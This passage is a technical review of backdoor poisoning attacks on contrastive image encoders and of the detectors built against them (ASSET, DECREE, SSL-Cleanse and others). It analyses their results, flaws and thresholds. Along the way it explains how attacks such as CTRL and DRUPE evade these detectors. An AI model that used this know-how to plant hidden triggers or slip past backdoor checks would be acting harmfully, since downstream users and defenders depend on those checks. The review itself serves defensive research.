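Several of these filters flagged poisoned images less often than clean ones. Against the checkerboard patch, Spectral Signatures removed 3,750 images, or 7.5% of the dataset. Removing that many at random would have caught about 188 poisoned images, but the filter caught two. This probably happens because, in a mixed pool, the highest scores go to images at the extremes of the variation between kinds of object, whether or not they carry a trigger.

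The two patch attacks are a weak test, however, because a backdoor that barely forms may leave little for a filter to find. Their triggers sent 404 and 435 test images to the target class, compared with 79 for a clean encoder, and their attack success rates were below 10%. CTRL is a more informative test because its attack success rate was 81.4% before any filtering.

Beatrix caught 73.4% of CTRL's poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell to 16.8% after Pan and colleagues retrained the encoder on the remaining data. The attack success rate fell to 46.6% with ABL and stayed about the same with Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE. Activation Clustering reduced it to 36.5% but discarded about a fifth of the clean images, and accuracy dropped from 85.3% to 78.6%. ASSET, the detector that Pan and colleagues propose, caught more than 90% of the poisoned images in all three attacks.

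### Why contrastive training hides poisoned images

Missing labels explain some of these failures, but Li and colleagues found that several detectors still did poorly on contrastive backdoors even when given labels. They argue that contrastive training itself mixes the backdoor with the encoder's normal task. To test this, they planted the same kinds of trigger in classifiers trained with labels and in encoders trained with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. In most comparisons, the attacker poisoned 1% of the data, choosing only images of the target class, and left any labels correct.

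In supervised training, the loss dropped much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, in some cases reaching almost zero within a few epochs, because the trigger alone was enough to predict the label. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar pace, because the encoder has to learn both the trigger and the truck in a poisoned image to match two views of it.

ABL depends on this difference in speed. When it flagged the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the most suspicious losses, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training and 2.4% in contrastive training. When it flagged 5%, it caught 99.4% and 39.6%, respectively. Li and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the low poisoning rate, but flagging 5% at random would catch only about 5% of the poisoned images. The losses in contrastive training must therefore help distinguish poisoned images from clean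 ones, though not well enough for a reliable filter.

The embeddings differ as well. In a classifier trained with labels, clean trucks and trucks with the trigger get the same label but form separate groups in the network's features. In a contrastive encoder, they overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap with an entanglement ratio. They build a pool of 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned images, which they treat as a class of their own. They then take 1,000 other clean images of the target class and find each one's $k$ nearest neighbours in the pool. For a class $c$, the ratio can be written as

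$$\mathrm{ER}(c) = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{x} \frac{\text{number of } x\text{'s } k \text{ nearest neighbours that belong to } c}{k}$$

where the sum runs over the 1,000 clean target images. If trucks are the target and the ratio for the poisoned class is 31%, then on average 31 of a clean truck's 100 nearest neighbours are poisoned images. Li and colleagues measured about that value for MoCo on CIFAR-100, and the ratio for the target class itself was similar. In supervised training, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images from any unrelated class.

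The overlap develops throughout the network. Li and colleagues cut an encoder off at successively later layers and trained a classifier on each version. From the earliest version to the latest, accuracy on clean images rose from 64.5% to 83.1%, and the ASR rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. The earliest version already classified most clean images correctly, although the trigger rarely worked on it.

Fine-pruning, which repairs a model by deleting neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, is also less effective because of the overlap. In a supervised classifier, deleting about 240 neurons reduced the ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In contrastive encoders, accuracy and ASR fell together, and removing the backdoor required deleting almost all the neurons.

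Giving detectors the labels did not solve the problem. Activation Clustering looks for a class whose images split clearly into two groups, but with a global trigger in a SimCLR encoder, the target class split less clearly than some clean classes. SCAn, which models how embeddings vary within each class, caught 28.0% of the poisoned images in the contrastive case and 63.0% in the supervised one, both at an FPR of 0.5%. Allowing an FPR of 2% did not improve the contrastive result. With a patch trigger, the same change raised SCAn's TPR from 28.4% to 76.7%, not far from the 85.5% in the supervised case, so SCAn is partly effective against some contrastive backdoors.

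### How trigger strength affects the overlap

In their earlier paper on CTRL, Li and colleagues derive how close a triggered image should be to the target class. Let $\tilde{x}_*$ be an image from another class with the trigger added, and $x$ a clean image of the target class. With $\alpha$ as the share of the embedding that comes from the trigger, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right] \geq \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

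The left-hand side is the expected similarity of the two embeddings, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound rises from 0.04 for a weak trigger ($\alpha = 0.1$) to a peak of about 0.55 near $\alpha = 0.78$, then falls to −0.05 at $\alpha = 0.95$. Because this is only a lower bound, the actual similarity may not fall with it. They therefore measured the overlap directly by counting how many of a triggered image's 100 nearest neighbours came from the target class. As the trigger grew stronger, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then dropped back to 0.

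Patch triggers behave similarly. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, Li and colleagues obtained an ASR of 9.8% for a patch one pixel wide, 57.0% for five pixels and 0.1% for ten. With BYOL and MoCo, the ASR peaked at ten pixels.

For both the supervised and contrastive cases, they also estimated how much information about the original image survives in the embedding once the trigger is added. In supervised training, a strong trigger removed nearly all of this information while the ASR stayed around 100%. The contrastive attacks worked best when some of it survived, which supports the idea that the truck itself is needed to connect the trigger with other trucks. Their evidence comes only from contrastive methods, and they leave open whether masked autoencoders behave the same way.

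### When the backdoor forms a visible cluster

Hou and colleagues seem to contradict this account. They plotted the embeddings of several attacks in two dimensions and concluded that "any clustering algorithms" could easily pick out BadEncoder and CTRL. Only the embeddings from DRUPE, an attack designed to blend in, mixed with those of clean images.

BadEncoder's attacker directly trains the encoder to group triggered images, so a tight cluster is expected. This does not really conflict with the findings of Li and colleagues, who studied attacks that only poison the data.

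It is harder to explain why CTRL's triggered images stand out. CTRL only poisons the training data, so Hou and colleagues misdescribe it when they suggest that this happens because the attack trains the encoder and the classifier together.

Trigger strength offers a better explanation. In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues found that the ASR begins to fall only after the overlap with the target class has declined. A classifier divides the whole embedding space into classes, so a triggered image can lie outside the cluster of truck images and still be classified as a truck. CTRL's attacker also usually makes the trigger twice as strong at test time as in the poisoned training images. Triggered test images could therefore form a separate cluster even if the poisoned training images overlap with the target class. No experiment has tested this explanation on the encoder that Hou and colleagues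 plotted.

The two findings also rest on different measurements. The entanglement ratio shows whether clean trucks have poisoned neighbours, while a cluster forms when poisoned images are close to one another. Both findings can be true if the poisoned images form a tight cluster among more loosely spaced trucks. Li and colleagues found such a cluster in a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10. On a scale where 0 is the smallest average distance between images of the same group, the triggered images scored 0.0 and every clean class scored at least 0.56.

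A filter can therefore look for unusually dense groups instead of distant ones. Li and colleagues tried this with two standard clustering algorithms, neither of which used labels, on a dataset with 1% poisoned images. DBSCAN took about ten seconds and caught 96.6% of the poisoned images, but wrongly flagged 10.2% of the clean ones. OPTICS caught 99.6% with no false positives, but took an hour and a half. Beatrix may have done comparatively well against CTRL because it looks for unusual combinations of features, and closely packed images share many features.

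Density filtering is sensitive to its settings. With a larger minimum cluster size, DBSCAN caught only 80.1% of the poisoned images, and the ASR after retraining was 43.8%, compared with 13.3% under the better setting. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the larger size caught 97.8%, but the retrained encoder still had an ASR of 59.8% because the few dozen poisoned images left were enough to keep the backdoor working. An attacker could try to spread the poisoned images out. DRUPE does something similar for triggered images by modifying the encoder, but doing it through poisoned data alone may be harder, since the trigger has to give those images something in common.

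## How does DECREE recognise a backdoored encoder?

Like the density filters, DECREE relies on triggered images having very similar embeddings. But a defender who downloads an encoder usually has no triggered images to examine. DECREE therefore searches for a pattern that gives ordinary images almost identical embeddings when applied to them. If a small pattern is enough, DECREE flags the encoder as backdoored.

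### What the trigger does to similarity

Feng and colleagues compared a clean encoder with a backdoored one, both trained on CIFAR-10. They calculated the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images, with and without the attacker's trigger.

| Encoder | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

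Putting the same patch on every picture makes them more alike, so the similarity between their embeddings rises a little even on the clean encoder. On the backdoored encoder it rises almost to 1, which means that pictures of a ship, a frog and a horse have nearly the same embedding once they carry the trigger. A cosine similarity of 0.9904 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees between two embeddings, while 0.2922 corresponds to about 73 degrees.

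Without the trigger, the two encoders give similar values (0.2193 and 0.2442), so a defender who measured only the similarity of clean images would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on encoders they had attacked with BadEncoder. The average similarity of triggered images was 0.99 for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, but between 0.87 and 0.93 for encoders trained on ImageNet.

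Feng and colleagues use "dense area" for the place where the embeddings of triggered images gather. In their plot, clusters of clean images closely surround it. They conclude that a small change to an image can move its embedding there, whereas a clean encoder has no such area and needs a larger change. Tao and colleagues plotted the embeddings from a BadEncoder attack and found the triggered images far outside the clean ones. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances between embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, so neither plot is enough to establish where the dense area lies. The disagreement matters little for DECREE, which measures how much of the image has to change, not how far the embedding moves.

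### Searching without a target class

Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that moves images into a given class. DECREE looks for a small pattern that gives the images it is added to similar embeddings, without specifying what those embeddings should be. In a backdoored encoder, the embeddings should be easiest to bring together at the attacker's target.

As in Neural Cleanse, a candidate trigger consists of a mask $m$ and a pattern, here called $t$. Stamping it on an image $x$ gives

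$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot t$$

For a batch of $N$ stamped images and an encoder $E$, the average similarity is

$$S(m, t) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{p=1}^{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(x'_p), E(x'_q)\big)$$

DECREE then solves

$$\min_{m,t} \; \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(m, t) > 0.99$$

where $\|m\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the mask's values. Feng and colleagues write the condition with a minus sign, as a loss that must stay below −0.99, which amounts to the same thing. The double sum includes each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1, but in a batch of 128 this adds less than 0.01 to the average.

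The defender supplies a shadow dataset, which is the set of images used in the search. Feng and colleagues normally used 1,000 images in batches of 128. DECREE starts from a random trigger, stamps it on the images, computes their embeddings and measures the average similarity between them. It then repeatedly adjusts the trigger's mask and pattern to shrink the mask while keeping the similarity above 0.99. The search uses no labels or downstream classifier, and it runs once per encoder rather than once per class.

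The requirement of 0.99 is strict. If 127 of the 128 stamped images had identical embeddings and the last one had a similarity of 0.25 to the others, the average would be 0.988 and the pattern would not qualify. A qualifying pattern must therefore affect practically every image in the same way. This fits the backdoors that Feng and colleagues set out to detect, in which one fixed trigger works on images of every class except the target.

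Even the attacker's own trigger may fail this requirement. It passes only narrowly in the CIFAR-10 example, and it would fail on the ImageNet encoders for which Tao and colleagues measured values of 0.87 to 0.93. The search can still succeed on such encoders if it finds a more effective pattern than the original trigger, but that pattern may have to be larger. In one example from Feng and colleagues, DECREE's trigger for a backdoored ImageNet encoder had a norm of 7,932, more than four times the 1,728 of the attacker's patch. It was still small compared with the whole image, so DECREE flagged the encoder.

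Some pattern will satisfy the condition on any encoder, clean or backdoored, because a mask that covers the whole image turns every image into the same picture, with the same embedding. A backdoored encoder can be recognised because a smaller pattern is enough. In the examples from Feng and colleagues, the patterns found on clean encoders spread over most of the image, while those found on backdoored encoders clustered towards the lower right corner, where the attacker had placed the trigger. DECREE uses only the pattern's size, so the pattern doesn't have to match the real trigger.

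### An error in the printed formula

The stamping formula above follows Neural Cleanse. In their paper, Feng and colleagues print the reverse:

$$x' = m \cdot x + (1 - m) \cdot t$$

Here a mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel and 0 replaces it. This convention cannot be right if the search also minimises the sum of the mask, because setting the whole mask to 0 would replace every image with the pattern, giving a similarity of 1 and a mask norm of 0. This solution exists for any encoder, so DECREE would flag every encoder as backdoored.

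The reported results also suggest that DECREE follows the Neural Cleanse convention. When Feng and colleagues made the attacker's patch larger, the norm of the trigger that DECREE found rose from 36 to 151. If the norm counted the unchanged pixels, it would probably have fallen. In the documentation for the released code, Feng and colleagues credit the Neural Cleanse repository as an inspiration and describe the program's output as the final L1 norm of the inverted trigger. Most likely, the paper's equations have $m$ and $1-m$ swapped, and the experiments minimised the replaced area. Implementing DECREE from the printed equations therefore requires swapping them back.

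### From trigger size to a verdict

A trigger with a norm of 300 is large for a small image and tiny for a big one. DECREE therefore divides the norm by the largest norm that an input image can have:

$$\mathcal{PL}^1(E) = \frac{\|\tilde{m}\|_1}{\|\hat{x}\|_1}$$

Here $\tilde{m}$ is the trigger found for encoder $E$, and $\hat{x}$ is the input with the largest norm. DECREE flags the encoder if this ratio is below 0.1.

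CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels. If channel values run from 0 to 1, an all-white image has the largest possible norm, 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Feng and colleagues report an average norm of 113.99 for encoders whose trigger is a 10 × 10 white patch. That is about 0.037 of the maximum, below the threshold of 0.1 (a norm of about 307), so DECREE flags these encoders.

The mask has one value per pixel position, but the reported norms seem to count each replaced pixel three times, once per colour channel. Feng and colleagues give the true patch's shape as 10 × 10 × 3, so its norm is 300. On this scale, the threshold of 307 corresponds to about 102 fully replaced pixels, or a tenth of the image.

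Norms from different papers may not be on the same scale. Tao and colleagues show a trigger with a norm of 168.82 that DECREE found on a clean encoder. Dividing this by 3,072 would give a ratio of 0.055, which is below the threshold and would cause a false alarm. They probably counted each pixel once rather than once per colour channel, in which case the maximum is 1,024 and the ratio is 0.165, above the threshold. A defender who reuses the threshold should check that pixels are counted the same way in the norm and the maximum.

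Neural Cleanse compares the triggers for different classes, but DECREE produces only one trigger per encoder, so it needs a fixed threshold. Setting this at 0.1 means assuming that all clean encoders, whatever their design or training data, need a trigger covering more than a tenth of the image. In the examples Feng and colleagues show, the trigger-to-image ratios were between 0.111 and 0.191 for clean encoders and between 0.043 and 0.054 for backdoored ones. The lowest clean value, from an ImageNet encoder, is uncomfortably close to the threshold.

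Feng and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that an attacker would not use a patch covering more than 20% of the image, because people would notice it, and that DECREE's ratio stayed below 0.1 for patches up to nearly that size. This argument concerns only backdoored encoders. Clean encoders must be tested to find out whether the threshold is low enough to avoid flagging them.

### Results on 444 encoders

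In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. All were ResNets, a standard family of image networks, in three sizes. The attack targets came from the datasets GTSRB (traffic signs), SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10 (animals and vehicles).

| Training data | Network | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 90 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
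| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 15 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP's image-text pairs | ResNet50 | 69 of 72 | 0 of 24 |
| Total | | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |

This gives a true positive rate of 99.1% and a false positive rate of 1.8%. The false positive rate is less certain because it was measured on only 111 clean encoders. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 6%.

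Across all 444 encoders, the AUC was 0.998. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the good result is not just due to a lucky choice of 0.1. However, a single threshold was not ideal for every group. The three missed encoders were all image-text models, and a slightly higher threshold would have caught them, but it would also have been closer to the ratios of clean encoders, such as the ImageNet one at 0.111.

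These results look better than a defender should expect in general, because Feng and colleagues included only strong backdoors. When the attack target was an image, the encoder had to have an ASR of at least 99% on the intended downstream task. When the target was a caption, it had to reach a minimum score on a measure of backdoor strength from Carlini and Terzis. The evaluation therefore leaves out encoders in which the trigger works on, say, 60% of images.

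This selection favours DECREE in particular because of how its search works. A trigger that fails on a substantial share of images probably leaves their embeddings scattered, and even one unaffected image in a batch of 128 can bring the average below 0.99. The search would then need a larger pattern to affect the remaining images, which would make the backdoored encoder look more like a clean one.

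The 333 backdoored encoders also cover only two kinds of attack. Feng and colleagues made 297 of them with the BadEncoder code, which modifies a clean encoder directly. They made the other 36 by reproducing Carlini and Terzis's image-text attack. According to the notes with the released code, they did this by fine-tuning an existing encoder on poisoned pairs. Their stated threat model is an attacker who adds a small share of poisoned samples to the training data, but none of these encoders came from a developer's ordinary training run on such data. In a separate, smaller test of poisoning-only attacks, DECREE missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL.

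### Different triggers

In further tests on CIFAR-10 encoders, Feng and colleagues varied the trigger's colour, position and texture. The standard trigger was a white 10 × 10 square in the lower right corner, and the target was a picture of the digit "one" from SVHN. Each value is an average over five encoders.

| Trigger | Ratio |
|---|---|
| White, lower right (standard) | 0.037 |
| White, centre | 0.044 |
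| White, upper left | 0.040 |
| Green | 0.082 |
| Purple | 0.081 |
| Random texture | 0.016 |
| Texture from an earlier attack, TrojanNN | 0.019 |

Position makes almost no difference, as expected, since the search can place its pattern anywhere. Colour matters more, and Feng and colleagues do not explain why the ratios for green and purple are more than twice the ratio for white. All the averages are below the threshold of 0.1, but where the average is 0.082, some of the five encoders could individually have been above the threshold.

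They also varied the size of the patch. The second and third columns below follow from the patch's dimensions, counting each pixel three times.

| Patch | Share of the image | Norm of the patch | Norm of DECREE's trigger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 75 | 36.44 | 0.012 |
| 7 × 7 | 4.8% | 147 | 44.38 | 0.014 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 300 | 113.99 | 0.037 |
| 12 × 12 | 14.1% | 432 | 135.19 | 0.044 |
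| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 588 | 150.76 | 0.049 |

DECREE catches the two largest patches because a much smaller pattern has the same effect on the encoder. It would miss them if it had to reconstruct the whole patch, since both cover more than a tenth of the image. For the 14 × 14 patch, the norm of DECREE's trigger is about a quarter of the real trigger's. Feng and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns only part of the trigger during the attack. Catching large patches is an advantage over Neural Cleanse, which missed large triggers in tests by Liu and colleagues. However, the two results come from different attacks and networks, so they don't prove that searching in the embedding space explains the difference.

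All these triggers are patches, which a mask and a pattern can represent well. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) points out that attackers can construct triggers in many ways, and that existing search methods do not generalise because they assume a particular kind of trigger. For example, a global trigger or a small distortion of the image's shape changes every pixel slightly.

Feng and colleagues argue that such triggers hardly work on encoders anyway. They replaced BadEncoder's patch with triggers from two attacks on classifiers: WaNet, which warps the image, and another that generates a different trigger for each image. On a ten-class classifier, the ASR was 10.2% and 10.0% respectively, about chance, compared with 99.7% for the patch. These results show only that two particular triggers fail on encoders when implanted with BadEncoder's procedure. Other global triggers can work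 on encoders, as CTRL's does.

### Fewer images, or images from elsewhere

DECREE does not seem to need many images. The average ratio for the standard trigger was 0.037 with 1,000 shadow images, 0.035 with 100 and 0.034 with 50. Feng and colleagues kept the batch size at 128 throughout, so any full batch in the two smaller tests must have contained repeated images.

The ratio fell slightly as the number of images decreased, probably because it is easier to find one pattern that works on 50 images than one that works on 1,000. A lower ratio does not hinder the detection of backdoored encoders, and DECREE can still catch a backdoor with 50 images. On a clean encoder, however, the same effect could push the ratio below the threshold and cause a false alarm. The reported results do not cover clean encoders at these sizes, so whether the false positive rate stays as low is unknown. Tao and colleagues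 warn that with too few images, the search can easily find a pattern that exploits the encoder's ordinary weaknesses. In their experience, a typical minimum is 15 images.

The images need not come from the encoder's training data either. Feng and colleagues used STL-10 images to inspect encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with traffic signs and house numbers as the attack targets, and the clean and backdoored encoders remained clearly separated. They argue that the choice of images hardly matters because the attack links the trigger to the target embedding whatever else is in the picture.

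This is a fairly easy version of the test, because STL-10 shows mostly the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. An encoder trained on medical scans might give all holiday photographs similar embeddings, since it never learned to tell them apart. A small pattern could then raise their average similarity to 0.99 even without a backdoor. A defender could first measure the average similarity of the unstamped images and look for a different shadow dataset if it is already high.

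Inspecting a CIFAR-10 encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, so repeating the search with a second shadow dataset would take little extra time for encoders of this size.

### An attacker who knows about DECREE

Feng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how DECREE works and modifies the attack to avoid it. They trained ten encoders at each of several strengths of this modification. Without the modification, the average ratio was 0.056 and the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7%. The weakest version raised the ratio to 0.084, still low enough for DECREE to flag, and reduced the ASR to 93.6%. A stronger version escaped detection with a ratio of 0.140, but its ASR was 69.9%. At a ratio of 0.276, the ASR was 31.0%.

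The attack's target is a digit from SVHN in the paper's main text but a truck from STL-10 in its appendix. The truck is more plausible, because the paper measures the attack success rate on an STL-10 classifier, which has no class for digits.

This particular modification makes the attack less effective. Feng and colleagues attribute this to conflicting aims, since the attacker wants all triggered images to resemble the target but not one another. But an ASR of 69.9% still means that the trigger works more than two times out of three. That could be serious in a system that reads traffic signs, and it may be enough for an attacker who can try again after a failure.

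The conflict also leaves more room than a threshold of 0.99 suggests. If every triggered embedding has a cosine similarity of $c$ to a single target, the average similarity among the triggered embeddings must be at least $c^2$, because the average over all pairs equals the squared length of the mean of the normalised embeddings, and that mean has a component of $c$ in the target's direction. For $c = 0.9$, the minimum is 0.81. A classifier might well still assign all these images to the target class, because their embeddings only need to fall somewhere in the region for "truck", which also has to cover trucks of different shapes and colours.

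One unsuccessful modification does not show that every attempt to avoid DECREE will weaken the attack. Tao and colleagues later tested DECREE on ten encoders backdoored with their own attack, DRUPE, and DECREE detected none of them. DRUPE had an attack success rate of about 97%, although the average similarity among triggered images was only 0.34. A backdoor can therefore work without tightly packed embeddings, which reflect how earlier attackers trained their encoders.

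## How does SSL-Cleanse replace labels with clusters?

SSL-Cleanse is closer to Neural Cleanse than DECREE is. It sorts unlabelled images into clusters with similar embeddings and treats each cluster as a class. It then searches for a trigger for each cluster and checks whether any trigger is abnormally small. Zheng and colleagues call these cluster assignments "pseudo labels" in their slides for the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV).

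In the SSL-Cleanse paper's example, the attacker's target is the Rottweiler, a dog breed. If the encoder embeds pictures of Rottweilers near one another, they form a cluster. The defender can then look for the smallest pattern that moves pictures of robins and boathouses into that cluster, without knowing that the cluster contains Rottweilers.

| | Neural Cleanse | DECREE | SSL-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
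| Model inspected | Classifier | Encoder | Encoder |
| Where the trigger should move images | Into a given class | Close to one another | Into a given cluster |
| Searches per model | One per class | One | Two per cluster |
| Sign of a backdoor | Trigger much smaller than those for other classes | Trigger smaller than a tenth of the image | Trigger much smaller than those for other clusters |

### Choosing the number of clusters

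SSL-Cleanse forms the clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that takes the number of clusters, $K$, as an input. K-means starts with $K$ centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Zheng and colleagues call $K$ the key parameter, and the choice matters because K-means returns $K$ clusters whether or not the data contain $K$ kinds of image.

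They judge each candidate value of $K$ by its silhouette score. For an image $i$, the score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the mean distance from the image's embedding to the others in its cluster, and $b(i)$ is the mean distance to the embeddings in the nearest other cluster. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. A truck image with a mean distance of 0.3 to its own cluster and 0.5 to the nearest other cluster has a score of (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5, or 0.4. If the distances were swapped, the score would be −0.4, which suggests that the image is in the wrong cluster.

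The average over all images gives one score for each $K$, and this score is lower when $K$ is too small or too large. With too few clusters, trucks share a cluster with ships, so $a(i)$ is large. With too many, trucks end up in several neighbouring clusters, so $b(i)$ is hardly larger than $a(i)$.

Zheng and colleagues plot the score against $K$ and look for the first elbow, where the curve bends sharply. They find it with Kneedle, an existing algorithm that draws a straight line between the ends of the curve and identifies points where the curve bulges away from it. On a jagged curve, a small bump can look like an elbow. This probably explains why the direct search produced 20 clusters for ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes.

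Their Sliding Window Kneedle (SWK) method smooths the curve first, by replacing each score with the average of the scores for neighbouring values of $K$. If $S(K_j)$ is the score for the $j$-th candidate and the window covers $w$ candidates on either side, the smoothed score is

$$\bar{S}(K_j) = \frac{1}{2w+1} \sum_{r=-w}^{w} S(K_{j+r})$$

Suppose the scores for 10, 20 and 30 clusters are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.08. The peak at 20 looks like an elbow, but smoothing with $w = 1$ lowers its score to 0.11, so the peak may disappear. On ImageNet-100, the first elbow of the smoothed curve was at 100 clusters, the same as the number of classes.

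Such an exact match is weak evidence of how SWK would do on other data. A defender with an unfamiliar encoder does not know the right number of clusters and so cannot check the result. The defender also has to choose the window's width, since a narrow window leaves bumps in the curve and a wide one can flatten a real elbow.

### Two triggers for each cluster

For each cluster $i$, SSL-Cleanse starts with a random mask $m_i$ and pattern $\Delta_i$ and stamps them on images. It then adjusts both so that the stamped images get embeddings similar to those of the cluster's own images. It does this twice with different penalties, because a patch trigger and a global trigger are small in different ways. With Neural Cleanse's stamping function $A$, the two losses have the form

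$$L_{\text{patch}} = -\big\langle f(A(x, m_i, \Delta_i)),\, f(x_i^j) \big\rangle + \lambda \, |m_i|$$

$$L_{\text{global}} = -\big\langle f(A(x, m_i, \Delta_i)),\, f(x_i^j) \big\rangle + \lambda \, \|m_i \cdot \Delta_i\|$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ is the image to be stamped and $x_i^j$ is an image from cluster $i$. The angle brackets denote cosine similarity. $|m_i|$ measures the trigger's area, and $\|m_i \cdot \Delta_i\|$ measures its magnitude as an L2 norm. As in Neural Cleanse, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

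A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values, which here run from 0 to 1. A 5 × 5 patch that contributes 0.5 to each of its 75 colour values covers only 25 pixels, but its magnitude is 0.5 × √75, or about 4.3. A faint pattern that contributes 0.02 to every colour value covers all 1,024 pixels, but its magnitude is only 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.1. A search that penalised only area would favour the patch and could miss the faint pattern. DECREE has this limitation because it minimises only the mask.

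Each search still produces one fixed pattern for all images, so neither loss directly covers a trigger that changes from image to image.

The trigger sizes are comparable only if the triggers work about equally well. A search can keep its penalty low by barely changing the images, but the resulting tiny trigger would be useless. Neural Cleanse guards against this by requiring almost every stamped image to reach the target class. Cluster membership is less clear-cut, because the loss rewards similarity to the cluster's images and there is no class boundary for a stamped image to cross.

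### Finding the suspect cluster

SSL-Cleanse applies Neural Cleanse's anomaly index to the trigger sizes, using clusters in place of classes. If a trigger is abnormally small, SSL-Cleanse classifies the encoder as backdoored and that trigger's cluster as the likely target. The sizes being compared must all be areas or all be magnitudes, because the two are in different units.

A positive result from SSL-Cleanse is more informative than one from DECREE because it comes with a cluster of images. A defender who looks through them and sees mostly Rottweilers has a good idea of which class the attacker targeted.

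Each additional cluster also adds a chance of a false alarm. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would fall far enough below the median to exceed Neural Cleanse's cut-off of 2. A clean encoder with 100 clusters would then have two or three false outliers on average, and the defender would flag nearly every clean encoder. In practice, SSL-Cleanse flagged far fewer, so very small triggers must be rarer on clean encoders than a normal distribution implies. The cut-off still has no firm statistical basis, and a false positive rate measured with 10 or 100 clusters may not hold for 1,000.

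### Results on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean and 600 backdoored ResNet-18 encoders. They used two datasets (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100), three contrastive training methods (SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo v2) and two poisoning-only attacks (SSL-Backdoor and CTRL).

SSL-Cleanse caught 450 of the 600 backdoored encoders (a true positive rate of 75%) and wrongly flagged 74 of the 600 clean ones (a false positive rate of 12.3%). Zheng and colleagues mainly report detection accuracy, the share of all encoders classified correctly. Half the encoders were clean, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 50% accurate.

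The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages, assuming that each attack and each dataset accounts for half the encoders. The CIFAR-10 figure is the total minus the ImageNet-100 figure.

| Group | Encoders | Correct verdicts | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 600 | 471 | 78.5% |
| CTRL | 600 | 505 | 84.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 600 | 483 | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | 600 | 493 | 82.2% |
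| All | 1,200 | 976 | 81.33% |

The gap of 5.7 percentage points between the attacks is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably not just chance. SSL-Backdoor was harder to detect even though its patch is visible, probably because the attack is often weak. Its trigger moves only some images towards the target, which leaves less for a trigger search to find. The gap between the datasets is small enough to be chance.

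CTRL may also have been easier to detect here than it would be elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues report a far stronger backdoor on ImageNet-100 than the CTRL paper did. If their figure is right, the detection result is weak evidence about whether the weaker backdoor can be detected.

DECREE's error rates were far lower, but Feng and colleagues measured them only on strong backdoors, most of which were made with BadEncoder. The two sets of figures therefore do not show which detector is better.

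### How many images the defender needs

Zheng and colleagues gave the defender a set of images 5%, 8% or 10% the size of the training set, and detection accuracy was higher with more images. That is 2,500, 4,000 or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, and about 6,500, 10,400 or 13,000 for ImageNet-100. DECREE found strong backdoors with 50 images.

SSL-Cleanse needs more images because each cluster must contain enough to represent a kind of object. With 100 clusters, 5% of ImageNet-100 gives about 65 images per cluster on average, and some clusters will be much smaller. Sparse clusters also make the silhouette score less stable, so a small sample can produce both poor clusters and the wrong number of them.

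The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. For CTRL with BYOL on CIFAR-10, SSL-Cleanse's main results and its ablation tests, which vary one part of the method at a time, appear to give different figures for the same setting. A copying error, a different set of encoders or an unstated change of settings could explain the difference.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the two ways of choosing the number of clusters on ImageNet-100, and detection was more accurate with SWK than with the direct search. This would be expected if the direct search finds 20 clusters, because each would then hold five classes on average, and the cluster with the Rottweilers would also hold other animals.

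Suppose the trigger gives images a similarity of 0.9 to Rottweilers and 0.3 to the other four classes in the cluster. The average similarity to the whole cluster is (0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 5, or 0.42. The backdoor is as strong as before, but the attacker's trigger scores low in the search, and the search may need a larger pattern to get closer to the cluster as a whole.

### When no cluster matches the target

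The clusters may not match the classes, even when their number is right. Saha and colleagues trained classifiers with labels on contrastive encoders, and even these got many clean ImageNet images wrong. K-means doesn't use labels, so many of its 100 clusters probably mix similar classes. SSL-Cleanse was still about as accurate on ImageNet-100 as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that a rough match between clusters and classes is enough.

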